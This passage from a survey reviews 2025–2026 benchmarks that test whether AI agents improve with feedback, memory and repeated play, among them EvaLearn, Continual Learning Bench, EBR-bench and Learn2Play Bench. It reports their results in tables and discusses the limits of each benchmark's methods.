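Restoring the scientific names helped on the education tasks but more often hurt on the biology ones. In six biology tasks, the most common choice in the literature isn't the best one. With the names visible, models drifted towards the common choice even when the feedback favoured another, and found the best option less often than without the names. Prior knowledge therefore interfered with learning, though "best" means best according to the statistical model, not a new experiment.

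Pareto also trained Llama 3.1 8B to maximise the area score, and the model improved on 14 of 21 tasks it had not trained on. This is only suggestive evidence that the skill can be trained, because a result at least this good would occur about one time in ten if training had no effect and each task were equally likely to improve or worsen.

LEAPBench returns a result after every attempt, whereas *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) makes agents wait. An agent has one simulated year and four greenhouse compartments to find the best way of controlling the climate for an unknown crop. It decides what to plant and when, whether to abandon a crop early, and which measurements to take. Three low-cost language-model agents planted all four compartments at once, waited, and then did so again, so the measurements they took during the season never affected what they planted. Their results were close to those of a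 standard grower's setting and clearly worse than those of a Bayesian optimiser that had started from that setting. Other methods did not make significantly better recommendations from the same evidence, so the agents' poor results seem to come from where they started and which experiments they tried.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found a similar weakness in stronger models. It took 20 decisions from the records of real biology laboratories and asked agents what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so a good alternative could lose marks. The agents also never saw the consequences of their choices, because each task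 was a single decision.

### Research skill as a saving in computation

The most favourable results for language models come from machine-learning research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure "experimental research taste", meaning how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

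The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budgets. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

with both times taken at the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes on a certain score after 40 hours and the model first reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model is the weaker one and the expert passed its final score after 4 hours, the multiplier is 0.1.

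GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore outperformed the experts, even though its average over six runs per task was compared with the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including salary.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The multiplier reflects savings in computing time, and it can grow faster than the scores because progress within a run tends to slow down. If the expert's score barely moves in the last 20 hours, for example, a slightly better model can reach the same score in half the time.

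TasteVal has no condition in which the researcher receives shuffled results or none, so it can't separate good use of feedback from good initial ideas. Prior knowledge could matter a lot, since language models have been trained on much of the machine learning literature. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it labeled none as having a component new to the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known methods.

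Some details do suggest that the models learned during the run. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and then only adjusted its settings. GPT-5 improved its solution after the 30th hour of computing in 21% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 43%. But the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or just noise. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was less protected against learning from noise.

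The tasks also give unusually clear feedback, because each submission quickly gets a reliable score. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own tests of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts in the baseline had the scores throughout. Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public data chosen to resemble its guess at the hidden test's contents. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

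## Tests that give a system a sequence of related problems

A sequence test gives a system a series of related problems, lets it keep its experience from earlier ones, and checks whether it does better on later ones. Much work comes in such series. For example, a data analyst answers many questions about the same database, and what they learn from the first should help them answer the tenth faster. The results depend heavily on how much the problems have in common, and test designers disagree about how to ensure they have enough in common.

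### Streams made from existing benchmarks

The easiest way to create a sequence of problems is to take questions from an existing benchmark and present them one after another. Wu, Tam and colleagues did this in 2024 with StreamBench, in which an agent works through a stream of questions and gets feedback on its answers along the way. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, objected that StreamBench mainly measured whether agents retained facts, and they wanted to know whether agents could reuse methods. For example, an agent that has solved 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0 might store the two solutions, which help only if the same equation comes up again, or a reminder to use the quadratic formula, which helps with any quadratic equation.

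Wei and colleagues turned ten existing datasets into sequences of tasks. Some consist of separate questions, such as the AIME mathematics problems and GPQA. Others are simulated environments where an agent needs many actions to reach a goal, such as AlfWorld, which describes household chores in text. For each new task, the agent searches its memory, puts the relevant entries in its input, makes an attempt, learns whether it succeeded and updates the memory. They compared more than ten memory designs, including two new ones, ExpRAG and ReMem. ExpRAG retrieves the most similar past tasks and shows them to the model as examples. ReMem also lets the agent pause during a task to prune and reorganise what it has stored.

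Memory helped a great deal in the simulated environments. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReMem completed 92% of the AlfWorld tasks, compared with 51% for a standard agent that stored no procedures. Across all four environments, the figures were 78% and 57%. Memory helped much less on separate questions, where Claude's average score was 0.54 without memory, 0.58 with ReMem and 0.59 with ExpRAG. Four of the other designs scored lower than Claude without memory. On AIME 2025, Claude solved 13% of the problems with or without ReMem.

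ReMem's gains over an agent that simply had its history tended to be larger on datasets whose tasks resembled each other. Wei and colleagues found a correlation between task similarity and improvement of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude. These figures are rough because there were so few datasets. Similarity may not be the only cause, since the datasets with the most similar tasks also include multi-step environments, where an agent has more procedure to reuse.

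The contents of the memory and the order of the tasks also affected the results. When the memory stored failures as well as successes, ExpRAG's success rate on AlfWorld with Gemini fell from 59% to 25%, while ReMem's fell only from 66% to 57%. In two of the environments, ExpRAG averaged 69% when the hard tasks came first and 57% when the easy ones came first.

### Can independent questions teach anything?

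In an August 2026 talk, Asawa said that the most common question about *Continual Learning Bench* was why the team hadn't chained existing problems, such as those from AIME 2025. Asawa answered that solving the first AIME problem probably won't help anyone much with the second. Benchmark designers choose questions that differ from each other, because a near-duplicate adds little to a measurement of what a model can already do. A system that fails to improve over a series of such questions may therefore have had nothing to learn from them.

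The small gains on AIME and GPQA fit this argument, but later results with repurposed streams are mixed. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) streamed four existing benchmarks to each of four models. Their system keeps records of past tasks and more general guidance, and a small controller learns from feedback when to use each. On MultiChallenge, a set of long conversations, the better of the system's two variants raised first-attempt success from 52.8% to 67.4% with GPT-5.2 and from 49.8% to 73.3% with Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, GPT-5.2 rose from 52.8% to 64.8%. On the programming exercises of BigCodeBench, the gain was at most about 3 points for three of the four models.

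Even unrelated questions can share something that an agent can learn. SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from a small number of software projects, so an earlier bug may lie in the same code as a later one. The conversations in MultiChallenge cover different subjects but share marking standards, which an agent may learn from feedback. Learning those standards is weak evidence of how the agent would cope with an unfamiliar database. Memory can also lower performance when the tasks have little in common. The playbook system ACE lowered first-attempt success on BigCodeBench by 10 or 11 points for three of the four models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

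*AgentCL*, published by Shu and colleagues in June 2026, offers a way to repurpose tasks and still know how they are related. Shu and colleagues argue that "naive" streams, which put tasks in a row without analysing how they relate, make it hard to tell what an agent has learned and reused. Their own streams build in reuse. In an invented example, the agent might write a function that reads dates, then one that totals invoices, and then a program that needs both to report sales by month. An agent that kept its first two solutions has an advantage on the third task, and the evaluators know exactly what it should have reused.

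Ordinary streams are an insensitive test of memory designs, because good and bad designs performed similarly on them. The constructed streams were built to make reuse helpful, so they can't show how often it would help in everyday work.

Other tests relate their tasks in different ways. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has 100 advanced tasks for agents that act in a simulated environment. In its learning conditions, an agent completes two related basic tasks before each advanced one. The benchmark compares this agent with one that attempts the advanced task directly. *AgentStream* (2026) lets evaluators run existing agent benchmarks either as isolated tasks or in sequence. Qin and colleagues cite FutureSim, a 2026 test that uses a naturally occurring sequence, in which agents forecast world events from news that arrives in chronological order.

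Asawa and colleagues themselves reuse old questions in one of their six tasks. Its 19 bugs come from two projects in the SWE-bench collection. The bugs from each project fall within a single year, so they tend to involve the same parts of the code. A sequence of reused problems can be a reasonable test of learning if someone has checked that the problems are related, and a plain list of AIME problems would fail that check.

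### EvaLearn's sequences of seven

A team from ByteDance and two Chinese universities wrote new problems for *EvaLearn* in 2025. They started from anonymised questions that users had sent to ByteDance's models. Four people read each question and kept it only if all four thought that a person could improve at such problems with practice. Nine others then wrote harder variations. To keep the set difficult, the team had three randomly chosen models attempt each question and kept only the questions that all three got wrong.

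The resulting set has 648 problems of six types: summarisation, classification, extracting information, logic, mathematics, and "sequential reasoning", which involves keeping track of a series of steps. Each of the 182 sequences contains seven problems of one type in random order, and a problem appears in about two sequences on average. Logic accounts for 102 of the sequences and each other type for only 13 to 17, so the overall scores largely reflect performance on logic.

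Many of the problems have several acceptable answers, so people wrote a rubric for each problem. In one, the system must find the exit of a maze of 12 by 12 squares from a description of the steps and turns of a walk through it. The rubric requires the correct exit, at column 7 and row 12, and the correct position after every movement. GPT-4o gives an answer one point if it meets every requirement in the rubric and zero otherwise. People checked a sample of these judgements and found that more than 95% were correct for every type of problem.

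Nine models attempted the problems under several conditions. Without experience, they saw each problem on its own. In another condition, they saw the earlier problems of the sequence together with correct answers that people had written. In the feedback condition, they saw the earlier problems, their own answers and the judge's comments. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent:

| Model | No experience | Correct answers shown | Feedback | Change with feedback |
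|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 | +10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 31.1 | 35.6 | +7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 31.2 | 35.2 | 37.4 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8 | 24.1 | 25.5 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 28.3 | 32.7 | +0.1 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3 | 29.0 | 31.2 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 36.4 | 41.5 | −2.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1 | 54.3 | 51.6 | −5.5 |
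| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 48.2 | 46.4 | −9.3 |

With 648 problems, a change of less than about 5 points could be due to chance. By that standard, three models improved with feedback, two got worse, and four stayed about the same. The average change was one point.

Feedback worked better than correct answers for seven of the nine models. Unlike a correct answer alone, feedback can point out where a model's own reasoning went wrong. But the two conditions overlap, because the rubric for a problem with a single right answer summarizes that answer, and the judge's comments may have revealed it. Averaged over the nine models, showing the correct answers lowered accuracy by about a point compared with no experience.

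A further condition, in which every prompt included the same three examples of that type of problem, helps to explain the largest changes. In this condition, o3-mini scored 60.0%, so more than half of its 10.5-point gain didn't require feedback on its own work. DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.9%, even lower than with feedback, so its decline looks like a general difficulty with extra material in the prompt.

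Two answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet illustrate how feedback can change a model's reasoning. When the model attempted the maze without experience, it turned the wrong way at the last corner and finished at row 4. When the maze came third in a sequence, the model began by defining left and right relative to the direction of travel, kept track of its heading and found the exit. The improvement may be learning, but one pair of answers can't rule out luck.

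*EvaLearn* also presents an answer by DeepSeek-R1 as evidence of learning, but the answer is wrong. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid of tiles with one movable space. R1 had difficulty with it, referred to an earlier correct solution that used several moves up, then one right and some down, and submitted a list with the same pattern. The third move would push the space off the top of the grid, and the board it ends with doesn't match the goal. R1 had copied the pattern of the earlier solution but not the method. Such copying could plausibly cause experience to lower a model's score, and R1's accuracy on logic problems did fall from 41.7% to 29.6%.

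The effect of feedback also depended on the type of problem. Seven of the nine models improved at mathematics, GPT-4o by 18 points, while seven got worse at summarisation. Accuracy rose fastest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, by about 2.1 points with each further problem.

Models' initial scores, measured without experience, poorly predicted which ones would improve with feedback. The three models with the highest initial scores were within 3 points of each other, but feedback raised one score by 10.5 points and lowered the others by 5.5 and 9.3. Across all nine models, the correlation between the initial score and the change is about −0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. *Chain-of-Experience* found a positive correlation, but it measured improvement on repeated problems rather than new ones. All nine models date from May 2025 or earlier, so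 *EvaLearn* gives better evidence that models can respond differently to feedback than about how current models learn.

### Six tasks with something to discover

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa and colleagues require every task to allow improvement that general training can't provide. The problems within a task must share hidden structure, and earlier problems must produce information, such as error messages or failed tests, that is useful for later ones.

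Six tasks, with 301 problems in total, met these conditions:

| Task | Problems | What a system can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
| Bug fixing | 19 bugs | The layout and habits of a software project | A second project replaces the first |
| Disease survival | 20 datasets | The factors that affect survival in a fictional disease | Five studies use different variables and codes |
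| Database questions | 40 questions | The naming and format conventions | A migration alters tables and columns |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three opponents | The opponent changes four times |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | How demand grows by product and city | The system sees a different store each year |

In the radio task, a transmitter may be silent for long periods. If a scan shows two signals, and a third appeared in two of the previous six scans, a system that remembers the third signal can report its channel as occupied but inactive. However capable it is, a system that starts afresh can't know that the third transmitter exists.

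Two team members reviewed each proposed task, followed by two or three specialists in its field. The specialists judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would be useful later, and whether performance should visibly improve. They spent an average of just over two hours on each round of review, and their comments led to revisions.

The survival task does not fit well with the requirement that earlier problems inform later ones, because the system is never told how good its estimates were. It has to improve by comparing the studies with each other. The specialists thought this was possible, but no system learned much this way.

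### How a database turns against its user

The database task shows most clearly how knowledge can help and then mislead. The data come from 150,000 Amazon products in three groups: office products, electronics and musical instruments. A specialist wrote the 40 questions. For each one, a system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer scores

1 − queries used ÷ 15

and a wrong one scores 0.

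The database has several traps besides its cryptic column names. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments have no table of categories, so a query that works for one product group may fail for another. One column gives an outdated average rating for office products and is filled in for only 30% of them.

In question 8, the system must find the number of verified purchases in electronics. A system that has learned from the earlier questions can use the table of reviews, "g2_reviews", and the column "vrf", which is 1 for a verified purchase. It can then count the rows with a single query and score 14 ÷ 15, or 0.93. A system starting afresh needs two or three extra queries to find those names, which lower its score to between 0.73 and 0.80, though a mistake would lower it far more.

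After question 20, the migration makes some of this knowledge wrong. Electronics gets a second price column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that worked earlier still runs without an error and returns an old price. For musical instruments, the migration adds "_legacy" to the name of the attributes table, removes some of its rows, and creates a new table to replace it. Review dates are now in separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original timestamps are blank.

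A system has to check each old belief separately, because always preferring whatever is new won't work. Office products, for example, also get a new column for verified purchases, but it covers only 70% of the reviews, so a system that relies on it will miss some. It is unclear whether the system is told when to start checking, since the benchmark paper says agents must detect the migration, but Asawa said in the August talk that the model is told about it.

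Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored highest on this task, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 0.55 per question with its experience and 0.21 without it, a normalised gain of 43.6%. Asawa and colleagues found that the system that did best overall often scored zero without experience, and that experience kept its score from falling so low. Most of that system's gain therefore came from avoiding failures rather than from finding answers in ever fewer queries.

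### Full histories against dedicated memories

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a way of keeping experience. The simplest way, full history, leaves everything so far in the model's input. It also produced the best result, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 25.4% of the available gain. The table compares normalised gains, in per cent, for the three models that the team tested with more than one method:

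| What the system keeps | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 6.2 ± 3.8 |
| Notepad that the model revises | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 |
| Extracted memories (Mem0) | 20.2 ± 5.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Playbook (ACE) | 8.6 ± 2.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Coding agent (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | not tested |

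With GPT-5.4, the three dedicated memories averaged 12.2%, compared with 20.1% for full history, though one of them, Mem0, matched full history. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full history. The dedicated memories therefore did worse on average, but not in every comparison. They were not reliably cheaper either. A complete run of ACE cost $62.80, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with full history. Gemini 3 Flash with full history reached a gain of 16.4% for $7.60.

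A more capable model did not necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7, from a more powerful class of models than Sonnet, gained 19.5% with its full history.

The 25.4% is an average of six different results. Based on the published scores, Sonnet with its full history captured about 71% of the available gain in sales forecasting, between 23% and 25% in the radio, bug-fixing and database tasks, 7% in the survival task and 3% at poker. Sales forecasting has just 12 problems but contributes almost half of the total, and the average for the other five tasks is 16%.

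Poker similarly affects the comparison between Sonnet's history and its notepad. The notepad did slightly better at sales forecasting, but at poker Sonnet won an average of 2.6 big blinds per hand without experience and only 1.0 with its notes. That loss accounts for about 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two methods. A note about one opponent's habits could easily mislead the model against the next, but the scores alone don't show whether this happened.

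The maximum scores also make the percentages look too low. To score the maximum in the radio task, a system would have to report all 13 channels from the first scan, when most of them are still silent. In the database task it would have to answer every question without running a query, and in the bug-fixing task it would have to repair every bug in one step. Even a perfect learner would therefore capture less than 100%, though nobody has measured how much less. Snorkel AI, a company that helped to develop the benchmark, is working on human results for some of the tasks, which would give a better idea of what is possible.

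### Failures of memory and judgement

In one failure in the sales task, a system overreacted to its latest result and gave too little weight to earlier data. It concluded that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later, it concluded that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580, about 16% a year. It had several years of data by then, and a steadier estimate would have fallen between the two forecasts. Its overall score for 75 forecasts worsened only slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936.

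In the survival task, a system failed to use information it had kept from earlier studies. Its fifteenth dataset lacked the variables, such as family history, that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The system had been given earlier studies that recorded those variables, but it concluded that the 28 groups belonged to some other study and gave them all the same survival estimates, the average for the current patients. It scored 0.005, barely better than if it had given every group that average.

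Splitting each gain into stability and plasticity suggests that the systems have different weaknesses. Sonnet with its notepad made the best use of old experience when conditions changed, but it adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the systems with full history made most of their gains while conditions stayed the same. GPT-5.4 with full history and ACE gained almost nothing when conditions changed. These comparisons are rough because they rely on the first few problems of each new phase.

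Asawa has suggested two reasons why a system that edits its own memory might do worse than one that keeps everything. Once a conclusion is in a file, the model may place more confidence in it and be less likely to revise it. Extra processing can also fill the input with irrelevant material. Asawa offers this as intuition. An experiment could test it, for example by giving a system the same notes marked as either certain or provisional.

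The advantage of full history may also depend on the length of the sequence. The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* have between 12 and 120 problems. An employee works through thousands, and no model could fit a complete record of those in its input. Asawa suggests that in longer tests full history might do worse and systems that update their weights might do better. Asawa and colleagues have not yet tested such systems, but plan to include some.

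### How firm is the ranking?

The error margins are so wide that much of the ranking is uncertain. Sonnet with full history and Claude Code are 1.5 points apart, with margins of 3.6 and 5.7 points. The range for GPT-5.4 with full history is 11% to 29%, which includes most of the other systems' results. Codex has no margin because the team could not afford to repeat all of its runs.

The published margins also leave out the uncertainty in the single runs without experience. At poker, GPT-5.4's total winnings in those runs ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds across the four methods other than Codex. The methods may differ in their instructions, which could explain some of this range, but luck could also have contributed.

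In late November 2026, the leaderboard for Asawa and colleagues' benchmark listed the same twelve systems with somewhat different totals. Sonnet with full history and Claude Code were now tied at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 was ahead of full history, by 22.4% to 18.9%, and the notepad's gain had doubled to 15.6%. Full history still beat the average of the three dedicated memories with that model, but its lead had shrunk from 8 points to less than 4. The ranking is too unstable to support a general claim that raw history is better than organised memory.

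The leaderboard has no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, because its newest model is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. Anthropic's release materials for Claude Fable 5 hint that newer models make better use of notes. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to a lasting set of files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's, though the size of either improvement can't be worked out from this ratio. Data Science Dojo's *claude fable 5* describes another test, in which each question in a series ran in a separate session, and reports clear progress from one Claude model to the next. Neither test is comparable with *Continual Learning Bench*.

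*Continual Learning Exam*, a more recent benchmark from October 2026, suggests that the difficulty has moved towards longer pieces of work. It tests systems on "ladders" of tasks in office-like environments that keep their state from one task to the next. Feedback and a chance to revise improved most systems' results, but those improvements did not consistently lead to completed ladders.

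## Repeated play of unfamiliar games, compared with people

In repeated play, a system plays the same game many times, or different versions with the same rules, whereas a sequence test gives it a new problem at every step. People can play these games through nearly the same interface, so several studies also compare how much models and people improve.

### Why the games are obscure or invented

A language model that plays a decent first game of chess has probably read a lot about it. To observe learning, evaluators need a game at which a model starts out weak and has room to improve. Epoch AI's launch report for EBR-bench, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), explains why the wilderness exploration game Earthborne Rangers suits this purpose. The game is relatively obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. It also consists almost entirely of cards with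 text, so poor vision is an unlikely reason for a low score.

*Learn2Play Bench* uses 20 original games. Commercial games have more depth than most research teams could build, but a model may have seen parts of them in training. Inventing a game gives evaluators more control over what a model could already know, and sometimes lets them work out the best possible score. *Learn2Play Bench* establishes that score exactly for 14 of its 20 games.

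A single attempt at a game can't show how a player responds to the result. In Earthborne Rangers, a player builds a 24-card deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. A player has to use a deck for hours to learn how good it is, then play again to compare it with another. Repeated play shows whether a model identifies its deck as a possible weakness and tries a different one.

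### Word games and eight students

In an early comparison with people, Wang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) on two word games and a set of AIME mathematics problems.

In their version of Twenty Questions, the player sees a list of 157 words, from "airplane" to "wrench", and has up to 20 yes/no questions to find the chosen one. A player who halves the list each time needs about eight questions, since 2⁸ is 256. The score is a standard ranking measure, which for a single right answer comes to

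1 ÷ log₂(1 + n)

where n is the number of the question that names the word. Naming it on question 8 earns 0.32, naming it on question 20 earns 0.23, and never finding it earns 0.

Each model played five games, wrote a short policy based on them, and then played 32 more games with the policy in its input. Claude's average score rose from 0.264 without a policy to 0.281 with one. If it found the word every time, that would be like finishing on question 11 instead of 13. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gained slightly less. Policies that the models wrote from the rules alone lowered all three scores, so the gains seem to have come from experience and not just from having a written plan.

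The other game, Who is Undercover, gives one player a slightly different secret word from everyone else's. The players give clues about their words and vote on who has the different one. With experience, Claude went from 4 wins in 32 games to 5, and DeepSeek-V3 from 8 to 9, changes that could easily be luck. With a policy written by people, Claude won 11 games and DeepSeek-V3 won 13, so both could evidently use a better strategy than the ones they had worked out themselves. None of the three models improved on the mathematics problems.

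Eight undergraduate and doctoral students then each played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions. By the end, all eight had a higher average score than Claude, the model that made the best use of growing experience. Most of Claude's benefit came in the first five rounds, and the benefit later shrank. DeepSeek-V3 got worse after the fifth round. Wang and colleagues conclude that people learned faster, and report that the students often improved noticeably after one game.

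The evidence that the students were better players is stronger than the evidence that they learned faster. An average over all rounds includes the starting level, so a student who knew from the outset to halve the list would beat Claude without learning anything. The students also relied on their own memory of their games, whereas Claude relied on software that kept updating its store of policies. Twenty Questions is also a familiar game, and a model could have learned in training to eliminate about half of the possibilities with each question. Claude's own policy included this advice, so its difficulty may have been in following it.

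### Flat scores at launch

EBR-bench uses a much longer game, the first five in-game days of an Earthborne Rangers campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A player can complete up to 21 objectives and has to discover what they are. Epoch AI gives each model the rules, a tool for looking up cards, a map and a folder for notes. The model's history is compacted several times in each playthrough, so the model depends on its notes to keep specific details. The standard run is ten playthroughs, and the model's score is the better of the last two.

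At launch on 1 July 2026, models played either 10 or 30 times. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

Epoch AI traced the low scores to two habits. One was poor control of fatigue, which hostile animals and obstacles cause. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds from a day, while random play leads to 3.5 fatigue per round and about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round and got fewer than 8 rounds, because they often pursued objectives without first dealing with the threats around them.

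The models also rarely experimented with their decks. A player chooses a background, a specialty and a role, which together allow 32 broad types of deck. Depending on the model, a single type accounted for between half and all of the exploratory playthroughs. Newer models did not experiment more, and the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many types as Opus 4.8. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through four learning playthroughs to reach the ones that counted.

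To test how much the models could gain from better notes, Epoch AI gave them a guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With this guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the ordinary ten-playthrough test. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so the small gain was partly due to shortcomings in the first guide.

### What changed by the end of the year

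Learning scores compare a long run with a separate run of two playthroughs. In July, they were still negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and several other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. Absolute scores also rose. The models' average performance rose above the median person's with the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the models occasionally matched the best person.

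Astra's first results were better still because it exploited a single overpowered card. It achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts this way, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a profile of one of the benchmark's researchers. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it could be. The card let a player bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the test is meant to involve, so Epoch AI removed it from the game and the reference material in September. Several other leading models scored about the same without the card, so their older results are probably still comparable.

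Banning the card makes the test a better measure of broad skill, but it also removes evidence of learning. A good human player would be proud to discover that one card changes the whole game, and the top human participant also used it. Comparing Astra's runs that used the card, from first to last, would show whether the model discovered the exploit through play or recognised it from the card's text at the start.

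The most recent results are more favourable. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with the 5 objectives that Opus 5.5 gained in October, unless that gain was specific to the one setting. Either way, the launch report's finding that models don't improve with practice no longer holds.

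### How much the settings matter

Compaction can change the results as much as practice does. In August, Epoch AI compared compacting at 250,000 tokens with compacting near the model's maximum input length. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower limit, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 of the 21 objectives, as large as the learning scores of most leading models in October. The limit made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

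More room for history therefore helped one model and hurt another. A long record preserves details but gives the model more material to search through. Epoch AI now uses the lower limit for all models except the Claude Fable series, the only models that benefited significantly from more room.

Other revisions make the launch scores hard to compare with later ones. The score was originally the average of the last fifth of the playthroughs. Since late July it has been the better of the last two, which gives a higher figure for the same play. The instructions also now state more clearly that the model must find the 21 objectives on its own. These changes affect learning scores less, because the long and short runs share the same rules and scoring method. But since September each figure has been based on five runs instead of ten.

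An outside organisation, Generality Labs, audited the launch version in July at Epoch AI's request. It considered the game itself extremely well constructed, but thought that the test made learning unnecessarily difficult. The models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Generality Labs proposed five changes:

- **Runs without notes or compaction**, to isolate what each contributes. Epoch AI considers the two-playthrough run a practical approximation, since it greatly reduces both.
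- **Regular reorganisation of notes.** It declined, because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted.
- **Many more playthroughs.** It tried runs of 18 and dropped them in September, because they cost far more and had little effect.
- **Warnings before compaction**, with compaction timed to breaks in the game. It declined, because coping with compaction is part of the ability it wants to measure.
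- **One compaction method for all models.** It found the idea compelling but kept each developer's own method, which is what customers are likely to use.

These replies are reasonable for a test of models as people use them. They also mean that a low learning score doesn't show that a model can't learn the game, and Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn. The audit's complaint about notes is still relevant to the later gains, because Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores. This suggests that note-taking was part of the original problem.

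### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench*, released in October 2026, uses 20 smaller games instead of one deep one. The player reads a description of the situation, picks from a list of valid actions and sees what happens. The player is told the goal but not the rules. In Poisoner, a king accepts or rejects dishes according to hidden tastes. In Plague, the player must find infected people who have no symptoms by watching how a disease spreads. In GemForge, the player combines ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems.

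Ten games are fixed, so every episode repeats the same situation and the player can refine a map, a recipe or a series of moves. The other ten are re-shuffled. In Poisoner, for instance, the menu changes between episodes while the king's tastes stay the same. An episode score of 100 equals the best known or estimated score for that game. Fifteen games last five episodes, and the five hardest last ten.

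Eleven models played all 20 games in the same harness, OpenCode. The table gives the average of each trial's best score, the average over all episodes, and the two measures of improvement introduced earlier:

| Model | Peak | Average | First-to-last gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
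| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

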